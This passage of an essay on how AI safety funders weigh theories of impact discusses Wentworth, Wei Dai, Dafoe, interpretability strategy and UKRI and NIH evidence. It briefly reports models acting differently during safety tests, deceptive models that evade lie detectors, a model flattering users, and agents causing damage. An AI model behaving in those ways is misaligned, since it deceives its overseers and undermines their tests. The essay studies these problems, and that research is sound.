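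Her bill would also need officials to write workable rules, developers to obey them, and the tests to catch the dangerous model in time. If each of these has a probability of 0.6, the probability of her whole chain is also 0.08. The more thorough proposal lost only because its applicant had written down more of the steps.

An applicant can also be too vague to benefit from this. If she writes that her research will "inform the debate", she gives no steps whose probabilities can be multiplied, so a strict reviewer may score her close to zero. The applicant who does best lists a few definite steps and leaves out the rest.

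Counting only the routes that someone can name has a similar effect. Suppose a newly trained official might influence any of twenty later decisions, with a 1 per cent chance of making the difference in each. If the chances are independent, she has about an 18 per cent chance of making the difference at least once, compared with the test team's 8 per cent. But none of those decisions would look worth mentioning on a form by itself.

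### Reviewers reward visible progress

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), alignment researcher John Wentworth blames selection. He compares his colleagues to the drunk in the old joke who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

Wentworth imagines two newcomers with short grants. Alice tries to find a way to get an AI model to reveal what it knows, and Bob works on debate between AI systems. After a few months Alice understands why her problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob has some small results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. The funders cannot easily measure how much his work helps humanity survive, but they can see that he is making progress on something.

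If the same thing happens to hundreds of newcomers, then even if they are all careful and honest, most of the field ends up working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter. Wentworth thinks most of them don't, though he accepts that under his model they could turn out to be the right ones to work on.

He thinks companies select ideas in a similar way. In his example, a chief executive called Sam wants to win the race to advanced AI and also needs a safety strategy. One expert's theory implies that racing is incompatible with safety, while another's, read generously, sometimes permits it. Sam makes the second theory official, and the version that spreads through his company is even more favourable to racing. If companies do choose this way, a theory of impact that depends on a company adopting an idea will look most plausible for ideas that suit the company's existing plans.

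A later reviewer, who voted against the essay, replied that much of what Wentworth calls searching under the streetlight is correct prioritisation by tractability. The objection is fair, because money spent on a problem is wasted if nobody can make progress on it, however important it is. The two disagree partly about whether anyone could make progress on the hard problems. Wentworth thinks people with roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist can, but he bases this on his own experience, including the researchers he saw at one conference.

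### Applicants write for the reader

Dafoe suggested in 2020 that many people judged research by its written answers partly because researchers have "grant incentives to tell a compelling, concrete, narrative" about what they intend to do. Their careers also depend heavily on what they publish.

If a funder asks the student in the earlier example who will use her thesis on chip exports, she will probably write that officials will. This may be true, but the main reason to fund her is that the thesis prepares her for a job in a trade ministry. She may then feel obliged to spend a month on a policy brief that nobody has asked for instead of learning how the chip trade works. The reviewer, meanwhile, sees another concrete story that is hard to tell apart from the others.

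Wentworth thinks something similar can happen before anyone applies for money. In another of his examples, Carol notices the hardest part of a problem, sees no way to begin, and goes back to something easier. She then finds a reason why the easier work is useful, perhaps that it will help with near-term AI systems, which may solve the harder problems themselves. If someone argues her out of this reason, she finds another. Asking Carol for a theory of impact would not redirect her, because she can always produce one. Wentworth admits that he is speculating about other people's thinking, and one reviewer called it "armchair psychologizing".

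### Does governance gain, or technical work?

Dafoe's essay suggests that, for people whose main concern is existential risk, technical safety work has simpler stories than governance, although people who expect theories of impact to push the field toward governance sometimes assume the reverse. He thought these people often concentrate on superintelligence because it offers the most novel, concrete and causally close ways for humanity to lose all its power. The person who could avert such a disaster at the last minute is usually a developer, so a preference for close causes favours technical safety work.

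One of Dafoe's less direct worries is that social media has arguably made political communities more polarised and less able to agree on facts. If democracies deliberate less competently, they are less likely to guide the development of AI well. It is hard to say who should act on this worry, and harder still to name the catastrophe they would prevent.

Both kinds of work include projects that are easy to describe and projects that are not.

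| | Easy to describe | Hard to describe |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | A test that developers run before they release a model | The mathematics of agents and their decisions |
| Governance | A limit on exports of AI chips | Helping democracies to deliberate well about AI |

The bias could therefore move money within the rows of this table without changing the balance between them. On average, though, governance probably loses more, because Dafoe estimates that written products make up about a fifth of its value, compared with up to half for technical safety research. If a reviewer counted only what each project will publish, a technical project could look up to two and a half times as good as an equally valuable governance project. This fits the complaint that funders lean toward technical work because it is easier to judge.

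Advocacy, by contrast, can gain from being easy to describe. Segerie advised people who want more coordination to simply work on coordination. This sounds more direct than studying the inside of a neural network, but it leaves out most of the steps between meeting an official and changing what companies build.

### Wei Dai's argument about legible problems

In November 2025 Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* that legibility can do harm in another way. His argument is about problems that company leaders and policymakers understand, while the criticism of theories of impact is about levers that funders can follow.

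Dai reasoned that leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or to let others deploy one, while a problem they understand remains unsolved. Solving such a problem therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time to work on the problems leaders don't understand, which won't stop them from deploying. So he thought that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value for reducing existential risk. His examples of legible problems were models that help terrorists make biological weapons and models that say they want to cause human extinction.

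In an invented example, leaders know about one problem but not a second. Researchers will solve the known problem in year 6, or in year 5 if more people work on it. The chance that they have solved the obscure problem rises by ten percentage points a year, reaching 100 per cent in year 10.

| What leaders do | Chance that both problems are solved at deployment, without extra work on the known one | With the extra work |
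|---|---|---|
| Wait for a solution to the known problem | 60% (year 6) | 50% (year 5) |
| Deploy in year 5 whatever happens | 0% | 50% |

If leaders wait, the extra work makes things worse, because it takes away a year that researchers needed for the obscure problem. But if someone explains the obscure problem well enough for these leaders to understand it too, they hold off until year 10 and deploy with both problems solved. Dai therefore considered making an obscure problem legible almost as good as solving it. He also thought it was better than working on the obscure problem directly, because developers are unlikely to adopt a solution to a problem they don't recognise.

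Critch had made a similar argument about preference learning in 2020, and Dai extended it to every problem that leaders already recognise. Dai also gives reviewers a reason to distrust a strong adoption link. A company readily adopts a fix for a problem it already worries about, so a project to supply one gets a high probability at the step where most safety projects look weak. By Dai's reasoning, the company's eagerness is a warning sign, because it may be waiting for the fix before it deploys. His argument also favours the hypothetical team's test over a technique for making models pass it, since a test can show leaders a problem they hadn't noticed.

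### Would leaders wait?

Several commenters disputed the assumption that leaders wait. One called it the "halt assumption" and pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" scandal involving the company's chatbot, Grok. Another expected competition to make leaders deploy even if researchers clearly showed them a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. If these commenters are right, the second row of the table is closer to the truth, and work on legible problems is valuable.

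In reply to a related objection, Dai suggested narrowing his claim from "legible safety problems" to problems that are "actually likely to gate deployment". His argument still holds with this change, but researchers then have to work out which problems would make companies delay deployment. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that such problems exist, and whoever fixes that model's faults will bring its release closer, as Dai predicted. However, thezvi complained that Anthropic's revised safety policy contains no mechanism that must stop an unsafe model before deployment.

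The case that prompted Dai's post is a good test of the narrower claim. Joe Carlsmith had announced that he was leaving Open Philanthropy to help Anthropic design the character and constitution of its model, Claude. Dai had wanted more philosophers to work on AI safety, but he felt bad about the news without at first knowing why, and traced the feeling to this argument. A commenter replied that a poor written specification for the model would be extremely unlikely to make Anthropic slow down, so without Carlsmith the specification would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon. That seems right for this job, because Anthropic could always release Claude with a mediocre specification. Another commenter said that someone inside Anthropic could explain obscure problems to its staff, and Dai hoped that Carlsmith would do more of this.

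Wentworth mostly agreed with Dai's conclusion but not with his reason. He worried less about lost time than about solutions to legible problems that make the obscure ones worse, and his main example was training models from human feedback. He was also suspicious of any argument that people shouldn't do a good thing because others will respond badly to it. Dai replied that the danger of AI capabilities work also depends on how others respond, since even a more capable system does harm only if somebody deploys it too early or fails to secure it. Wentworth had already tried to separate the two cases by saying that capabilities research directly builds a dangerous thing. Dai's reply is strong for theoretical capabilities work, which builds nothing by itself, but weaker for building an actual system, which could also do damage during training or testing, as another commenter noted. OpenAI's agents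 did this kind of damage at Hugging Face the following July.

A different reply was that legibility depends on who is looking, and when. Its writer cited a 2023 talk in which Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research asked how current technical work could improve the alignment plan of a developer close to deploying a transformative system. Shlegeris could already see some problems that were obscure to developers in 2023 but that they might notice just before deployment, so it would be useful for researchers to have solutions ready by then. On this view, technical safety researchers and Dai agree about working on neglected problems but disagree about which ones leaders will notice without help, and Dai is more pessimistic than most about philosophical problems.

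Dai also anticipated an objection, which he attributed to Paul Christiano, that legible problems are sometimes prerequisites for obscure ones. On this view, people who learn to align today's models may gain the skills to align much more capable ones. Dai answered that there may be even more obscure problems, which would be safer and more valuable to work on. He did not show that the prerequisites were unnecessary.

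### The case for being legible

If outsiders can check a claim, they can also refute it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed its priorities partly because its prediction about sparse autoencoders was specific enough to be proved wrong. Critics could accuse Anthropic of abandoning its pledge to pause because the company had written the pledge down, whereas nobody could make a comparable accusation against a developer that had only promised to be careful.

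If an adviser's influence consists of private conversations, outsiders can't tell whether she is giving good advice. Her funders have to rely on her reputation, though trusted advisers can be wrong, as General Groves was. Funding work that is hard to assess therefore tends to introduce a different bias, towards people the funder already trusts.

Dai's argument has the same difficulty. When a commenter asked for an example of an illegible problem, he replied that he had kept the post abstract because most people would fail to understand an example or dismiss it as unreal. This may well be true, but it means that a reader's scepticism counts as a sign of illegibility, however good the reader's reasons are. One commenter suspected that many neglected problems are neglected "for good reason". Another, who was giving up income to work on problems that others overlook, wondered how anyone could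 tell the people doing worthwhile illegible work from those wasting their time.

Dai did become more specific. He pointed one sceptic to an earlier list of philosophical problems, and the sceptic replied that people could solve most of them after building a very capable AI, as long as it remained open to correction. The two could then argue about whether the public might misuse the power to correct it. Five days after the original post, Dai published *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize*, a list drawn from his own writing. One entry is that human morality often grows out of competition for status, with frightening results. Another is that short pauses in AI development may be worth surprisingly little compared with long ones, because AI poses many separate risks. People can dispute both claims now that Dai has named the problems.

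Legible problems may also be easier to solve. The commenter who discussed Carlsmith's job argued that the best time to work on a danger is just before AI becomes capable enough to cause it. By then researchers can demonstrate the danger in deliberately flawed models and test remedies on them. These demonstrations also make the danger legible to leaders.

Being able to refute claims helps only if someone later checks them. Until funders compare applicants' plans with what happened, they risk favouring projects that are easy to describe without learning which descriptions were wrong.

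### What could funders do about it?

Reviewers could supply the missing links themselves by asking of every proposal who adopts the result, who enforces it, and what rivals do next. The legislator's bill and the safety test would then both come out at about 0.08. This takes little effort, since the questions are the same each time.

Applicants would have less reason to invent a reader for their papers if funders also asked about the research benefits included in Dafoe's field-building model. A funder could ask a student what she expects to know in three years that few others will, and who might then employ her. These questions would still require her to make claims that could turn out to be false.

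Dafoe proposed a diverse portfolio as a remedy. A funder could, for example, reserve a fifth of its money for work without a short chain to impact and have specialists choose the projects. The fraction would be arbitrary, but vague projects would no longer compete directly with concrete ones. Wentworth wanted more people with the training to make progress on hard problems, in a community mostly separate from the existing field. One reviewer found the proposal to recruit smarter people neither interesting nor insightful. Separate venues might still help, because researchers who work on the same hard problem can recognise partial progress that a general reviewer would miss.

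For problems that leaders overlook, the remedy depends on why they overlook them. A commenter on Dai's original post distinguished four reasons:

- the problem will affect future systems but not today's;
- it takes a long chain of reasoning to understand;
- it depends on noticing that people have a mistaken assumption about existing systems;
- it is emotionally or politically inconvenient.

A laboratory demonstration could help when a danger lies in the future, and a patient explanation could help when the reasoning is long. Neither would do much when the problem is inconvenient. A minister who understands a problem but doesn't want to hear about it needs pressure from voters or colleagues who do.

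Dai and another commenter, Will Petillo, arrived at a more general remedy, persuading leaders that important problems they cannot see probably exist. Leaders would then stop treating solutions to all the known problems as permission to proceed. But they would have no obvious point at which to proceed, since there could always be another unseen problem. Dai replied that humanity should stop developing AI for now and search patiently until it seems to have found the most important considerations. Few leaders would agree to that because of problems nobody has yet described.

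### How would anyone know that there is a bias?

A funder could test the effect of chain length by writing forty past proposals in two versions, one with two links and one with five, while keeping the project the same. Each reviewer would see one randomly chosen version of each proposal. If the short versions scored consistently higher, reviewers would be rewarding proposals for leaving out links.

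Testing whether reviewers overvalue checkable work requires data on how funded projects turned out. If reviewers demand more of vague projects than of concrete ones, the vague projects that barely won funding should do better, on average, than the concrete ones that barely won it. If both groups do equally well, reviewers were probably right about the vague projects they rejected. But vague projects are also harder to judge afterwards. A panel that has not seen the original applications could interview the people each project was meant to influence, though it would need many projects because great successes are rare.

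An interviewer could check whether applicants shape their stories by asking them in confidence, after the funding decision, what they thought the main value of their project was. Large differences between these answers and the application form would support Dafoe's remark about incentives. A funder that added or removed its question about impact could also compare the projects people proposed before and after the change.

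Interpretability counts against the simplest version of the charge, because the field stayed popular with experts and newcomers although several of its nineteen theories of impact were vague. Reviewers who cared mostly about short chains would have been less enthusiastic. A preference for visible progress more easily explains the field's popularity, since interpretability researchers could show a feature or a circuit they had found, much as Bob could show his results.

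## Should research be planned backward from a goal or forward from what can be learned?

A theory of impact calls for backchaining, or planning backward from the desired outcome. Many scientists forward-chain instead, choosing a question because someone could make progress on it now and finding uses for the answer later. A funder who judges proposals by their theory of impact could be using the wrong test, even if they apply it fairly.

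Suppose two researchers both study AI models that deceive people. One starts from a developer's decision about whether to release a model, concludes that the developer needs a way to tell lies from mistakes, and spends a year testing lie detectors. The other notices that a model gives strange answers about what it knows, and spends a year finding out why. The first researcher's plan is easier to explain in a grant application, but the second researcher's findings might be what makes her detector work.

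### The case for starting from the goal

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which gave up on full reverse-engineering in 2025, makes the most detailed case for backchaining. Its researchers start a focused project with a theory of change. They then choose a stepping stone, called a North Star, and a proxy task, which is a measurable job on today's models that should track progress toward the North Star. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, the larger aim is to test how well aligned future models are, the North Star is to stop models from acting differently during tests, and the proxy task is to suppress that behaviour in one current model.

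The team's main reason is that it wants its work to produce results within about ten years. It especially values work that would be useful within two to five years, because it thinks very advanced AI could arrive that soon and considers those scenarios the most important to influence. But it would want quick feedback even if it had twenty years, because it thinks long-term progress usually breaks down into shorter steps and that researchers who can see whether a step worked get further for the same effort.

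The other reason is that curiosity often leads to results that don't matter. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that researchers fool themselves very easily, and that even a true insight may not be useful. His team also thinks the field already does too much curiosity-driven work, because many researchers enjoy it most. This is a claim about what an additional researcher should do. The team agrees that some of the field should follow its curiosity, though its members disagree about how much. Most of the team's evidence comes from its own disappointing year with a single technique, sparse autoencoders.

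Backchaining can also lead researchers to work on the wrong problem. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly write "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a benchmark of such confessions but miss a model that deceives people strategically. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critical post on the EA Forum, argues that this is the usual result, and that researchers stop trying to understand the model once they have a number to improve. The Google DeepMind team recommends continually asking how success on the proxy task could fail to advance the real goal, and changing the task when that happens.

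### Could Newton have written a theory of impact?

Richard Ngo objected to backchaining, or planning backward from a goal, in his 2023 reply to Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's critique of interpretability. He wrote that nobody could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical value. Ngo thought alignment researchers often reason too much from the end states they want, and most machine-learning researchers too little. He considered interpretability the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning and thought that was reason enough to do it, but he agreed that too many junior researchers were probably choosing it.

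Like Google DeepMind, Ngo wanted researchers to look for questions on which they could get feedback. They disagree about whether a researcher needs to know beforehand what the answer will be used for.

In December 2025 Ngo repeated the objection in the discussion of Google DeepMind's new approach. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. He suspected that the habit of thinking about impact, which he associated with effective altruism, had steered his generation of safety researchers away from even attempting a scientific breakthrough.

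These examples are weaker than they look. Galileo couldn't have predicted the most important consequences of his astronomy, but he could name practical uses for it in advance. He promoted the telescope to the Venetian government as a way to spot distant ships, and proposed using Jupiter's moons to find longitude at sea. The examples are also all successes. Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher who works on interpretability, gives a similar list in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). People considered number theory irrelevant until modern encryption, and many mocked neural networks as a dead end before they took over the field. Such lists leave out the obscure subjects that stayed obscure, so they can't show how often curiosity-driven research becomes useful. Even when it does, it can take centuries, as it did with number theory.

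Potts nevertheless conceded that he could not point to a success story for interpretability in AI safety. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users to an extreme degree, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, nobody needed to look inside the model to fix it. He wrote that if his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on huge amounts of behavioural testing for now and invest in interpretability for when those tests began to fail. Within two months, Anthropic faced roughly that failure of behavioural testing in Sonnet 4.5, and interpretability researchers helped with it. This supports Ngo's view, although Potts had reached his conclusion by asking what a risk assessor would need, which is backchaining.

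Segerie later moved somewhat closer to Ngo's view. In his review of the critique, he wrote that he had dismissed the value of understanding how models work, and that he now had more sympathy for exploratory projects whose uses were not yet known. He still thought he had been right about the field's priorities.

Others in the 2025 discussion defended planning. One commenter replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, so people who think such improvements can substantially reduce the risk should usually prefer them to a search for deep theory. Another asked whether curiosity had also driven AI research until companies took over, and so had helped create the current problem. Ngo answered that the early researchers had been trying to understand thought, and that deep learning took off when the field set this aside to pursue measurable scores. He admitted that it is easy to construct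 such a story in hindsight.

The commenter thought that people could rely on good habits such as curiosity when the world changed slowly and they could learn from their mistakes, but that somebody has to reason about consequences in a fast-changing world that may allow only one attempt. The commenter also admitted that humans are very bad at this. Ngo replied that if people are bad at something, they should look for strategies that don't depend on it. Both points are sound. AI safety's deadline makes planning more necessary, but plans are also less likely to be right because the problem is new.

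### Several theories instead of one

Looking back at his 2022 list after Segerie's critique, Nanda largely agreed with Ngo's and Shah's replies. He said he went back and forth on whether researchers should think about theories of impact from day to day or just do good science and pick up easy, useful results along the way. In either case, he thought it better to have several theories in mind than to plan backward carefully from one specific and fragile theory.

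His team at Google DeepMind kept some of this in its later advice. For exploratory projects, it recommends starting in a "robustly useful setting", one that looks promising from several points of view, not just under one theory. Researchers may then follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, before looking for a task where their discovery helps. They may extend the period once. The team wants to hold work on toy models and very small language models to a higher standard, because those models' quirks may not carry over to the systems that matter.

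Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which repaired the Sonnet 4.5 tests, works more loosely. According to Google DeepMind, the team takes an interesting question or odd behaviour and tries everything it can think of until it understands it. Lindsey finds measurable tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the work. Google DeepMind cites the repair both as its motivating case for goal-directed research and as an example of Lindsey's approach. Both descriptions are fair, because the question came from a broken safety test and people who were free to experiment found the answer. Google DeepMind thinks Lindsey's team is unusually good at this and that many other researchers would need stricter limits.

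Governance researchers can't run a two-week experiment to see whether a treaty works. Dafoe explained how they can still prepare by quoting Eisenhower's line that plans are useless but planning is indispensable. He had learned a great deal by trying to work out how countries might control AI together. He found these lessons hard to write down, but said he could draw on the most important ones in whatever situation arose. This is a good reason to attempt a theory of impact even in a field where it will be wrong. It doesn't justify funders scoring the written theory, because Dafoe expected the plan itself to be useless.

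### Tractable work with very large effects

In a series of posts in 2022, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside proposed another way of choosing research. They thought a small share of research produces most of the value because the factors that make research succeed multiply. A researcher needs time, drive, computing power, good collaborators, taste and ideas, and being near zero on one cancels strength in the others. A researcher who is twice as good as a colleague on five such factors would produce 2⁵, or 32, times as much if the factors multiply, but only twice as much if they add.

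Hendrycks and Woodside advised researchers to look for such results at the "edge of chaos", between areas too confused for anyone to make progress and areas so orderly that others have already found the easy results. They suggested asking whether a field has changed much in the past year and whether it is still unclear which methods will succeed. They also suggested keeping a list of ideas that don't work yet and returning to it as AI improves. Their favourite example was designing a way to measure a problem, which lets many other people work on it.

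Hendrycks and Woodside objected to one kind of backchaining, which starts from an all-powerful superintelligence and asks how to prove it safe. They argued that researchers who do this get almost no feedback and dismiss measures that would merely reduce the risk. They preferred to study small versions of a problem in existing systems. They accepted that such work is less obviously connected to extinction, but thought the faster learning more than made up for this.

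But Hendrycks and Woodside didn't want researchers to follow whatever worked. They worried that safety research would make AI more capable, and wanted researchers to measure this side effect. For example, systems that classify images well also tend to be better at noticing unfamiliar images. On the trend they plotted, even a perfect classifier would score only about 88 per cent at noticing them, so someone has to work on the safety problem itself. Measuring this side effect requires a researcher to know which outcomes matter, but not the whole path to them.

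Hendrycks and Woodside's advice also suits a deadline better than pure curiosity does, because they wanted researchers to start early on simple measures that others could test for years before a crisis. They pointed out that mathematicians accepted a faulty proof of the four-colour theorem for years before someone found the mistake. The weak point of their advice is the "edge of chaos", which is easier to recognise afterwards. Researchers using their questions would be as likely to choose a fashionable field as an important one.

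### What happened when British funders asked everyone?

Public science funders have far more experience of asking researchers to plan backward. The UK research councils introduced "Pathways to Impact" in 2009. According to the University of Manchester's *Changes to UKRI Pathways to Impact*, applicants wrote two pages on how they would reach potential users outside universities, and a summary of up to 4,000 characters on who would benefit and how. The summary alone could be four times as long as the plan for impact that the Survival and Flourishing Fund allows.

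Chubb and Watermeyer (2016), in *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact*, analysed what 50 academics in Britain and Australia thought of impact statements in funding applications. Their blog post *Impact sensationalism* (2016) quotes a British professor: "If I want to do basic science I have to tell you lies." Another said they would not have believed their own claims but thought the claims would help get the money. Academics in theoretical subjects felt the most strain. An Australian professor thought the question was as silly as asking Columbus to announce that he was going to discover the West Indies. Columbus did have a goal, a western route to Asia, which won him the money for a voyage that found something else.

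The British councils had not required every applicant to describe a route to impact. Those who saw none could explain why, and the councils said that excellent research came first. The interviewees disagreed about whether impact affected their own decisions when reviewing grants. Aidan Byrne, a former head of the Australian Research Council, said that a small number of proposals had gone too far, but that most were accurate and expert reviewers could tell which claims were plausible.

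Interviews can show that some academics exaggerated, but not how many did or whether honest applicants lost money as a result. The interviews also seem to be early evidence, since Reed and Chubb (2018), in *Interrogate your reasons for engaging in impact*, date a set of 51 in the two countries to between 2011 and 2013, when the requirement was new. More positively, Chubb's doctoral thesis, *Instrumentalism and Epistemic Responsibility*, found that a sense of responsibility was a key reason why academics engaged with impact.

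The councils dropped the separate statements on 1 March 2020, but not because of exaggeration. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees them, had decided on the change in December 2019. Research Professional News' *Memo reveals plans to scrap Pathways to Impact* describes it as part of a drive to reduce bureaucracy. In its official notice, *Pathways to Impact* (2020), UKRI said that the requirement had helped to change the research culture and that a separate section was no longer necessary. It also thought one format did not suit every subject. The engineering and physical sciences council stopped scoring impact separately, but still asked reviewers whether a project's approach to achieving impact was appropriate. Two years later, UKRI was consulting again on the role of impact in proposals, according to Research Professional News.

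The British case is useful evidence about applicants' incentives, but it doesn't show that planning backward produces worse research, because UKRI cited no comparison of applicants' predictions with what happened. The incentives probably carry over to AI safety, where applicants also compete for money. The pressure to exaggerate could be weaker there, because people who work on AI risk, unlike pure mathematicians, have usually chosen their field for the sake of an outcome. But expert reviewers will also find exaggeration harder to spot, since none of them has seen an AI catastrophe averted.

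### Do basic grants pay off less often?

In *The applied value of public investments in biomedical research*, Li, Sampat and Azoulay (2017) followed 365,380 grants made from 1980 to 2007 by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest single funder of life-science research. These were almost all the grants NIH made in that period. They looked for patents that came directly from a grant, and for company patents that cited an article the grant had paid for. To separate basic from applied work, they used software to match each grant's abstract to a standard medical vocabulary, and counted the grant as disease-oriented if the software found the name of a disease. Half of the grants were disease-oriented by this measure.

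| Type of grant or link | Share of grants |
|---|---|
| A patent directly acknowledged the grant | 8.4% |
| A company patent cited the grant's research | 31% |
| The same, for disease-oriented grants | 35% |
| The same, for other grants | 30% |

Applied work therefore had only a small advantage. The two groups did about equally well on patents for approved drugs, though the grants that were not disease-oriented seemed to take longer. Li and colleagues also compared grants on topics for which NIH had requested proposals, about a quarter of the total, with grants for scientists' own ideas. This is the closest comparison to backward and forward planning, and the results were again similar, with slightly more approved drugs from the topics NIH had chosen.

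NIH grants led to research that companies cited nearly four times as often as they led to patents of their own. Most of the practical use came through people outside the project, whom many applicants would probably have struggled to name in advance. This supports Ngo. However, NIH is a medical agency, and its reviewers presumably turned down much basic research with no bearing on health. The study compares basic with applied work inside a field already chosen for a purpose, so it is weak evidence for pursuing curiosity about just anything.

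A patent may also cite an article for legal reasons even if the inventor learned little from it, and the study did not count research that reached a patent through a second article. Grants were not randomly assigned, so the basic projects may have been stronger or weaker than the applied ones from the start.

Basic research looks better in studies that start from successes. NIH funding contributed to published research behind all 210 new drugs that American regulators approved from 2010 to 2016, and more than 90 per cent of that funding went to basic research on the drugs' biological targets. But this count leaves out basic research grants that led to no drug.

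### How much does the deadline matter?

Li and colleagues tracked grants for up to 25 years, and the share linked to a patent generally kept rising as the grants aged. A company can use a discovery in year 20 as well as in year 5, but a safety researcher may not have 20 years.

Suppose a goal-directed project has a 10 per cent chance of producing a useful result within five years and no chance after that, while an exploratory project has a 20 per cent chance, but its result is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 25 years.

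| Time left | Goal-directed project succeeds in time | Exploratory project succeeds in time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10% | 4% |
| 10 years | 10% | 8% |
| 20 years | 10% | 16% |

The exploratory project is the better choice only if more than twelve and a half years remain. If a funder thinks five years and twenty years are equally likely, both projects have a 10 per cent chance of success. Google DeepMind would then choose the goal-directed one, because it gives more weight to the short scenarios. Ngo could reply that an exploratory success would be worth more. If it were worth twice as much, exploration would be the better choice with ten or twenty years left, but not with five.

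Nobody has measured these delays for AI safety as Li and colleagues did for medicine, but researchers have some control over them. A discovery about a current frontier model can help with that model's next safety test, while one about a toy network may need years of further work before it is useful. A researcher studying why models give strange answers could therefore shorten the delay, with little loss of freedom, by choosing a model that a developer is about to release.
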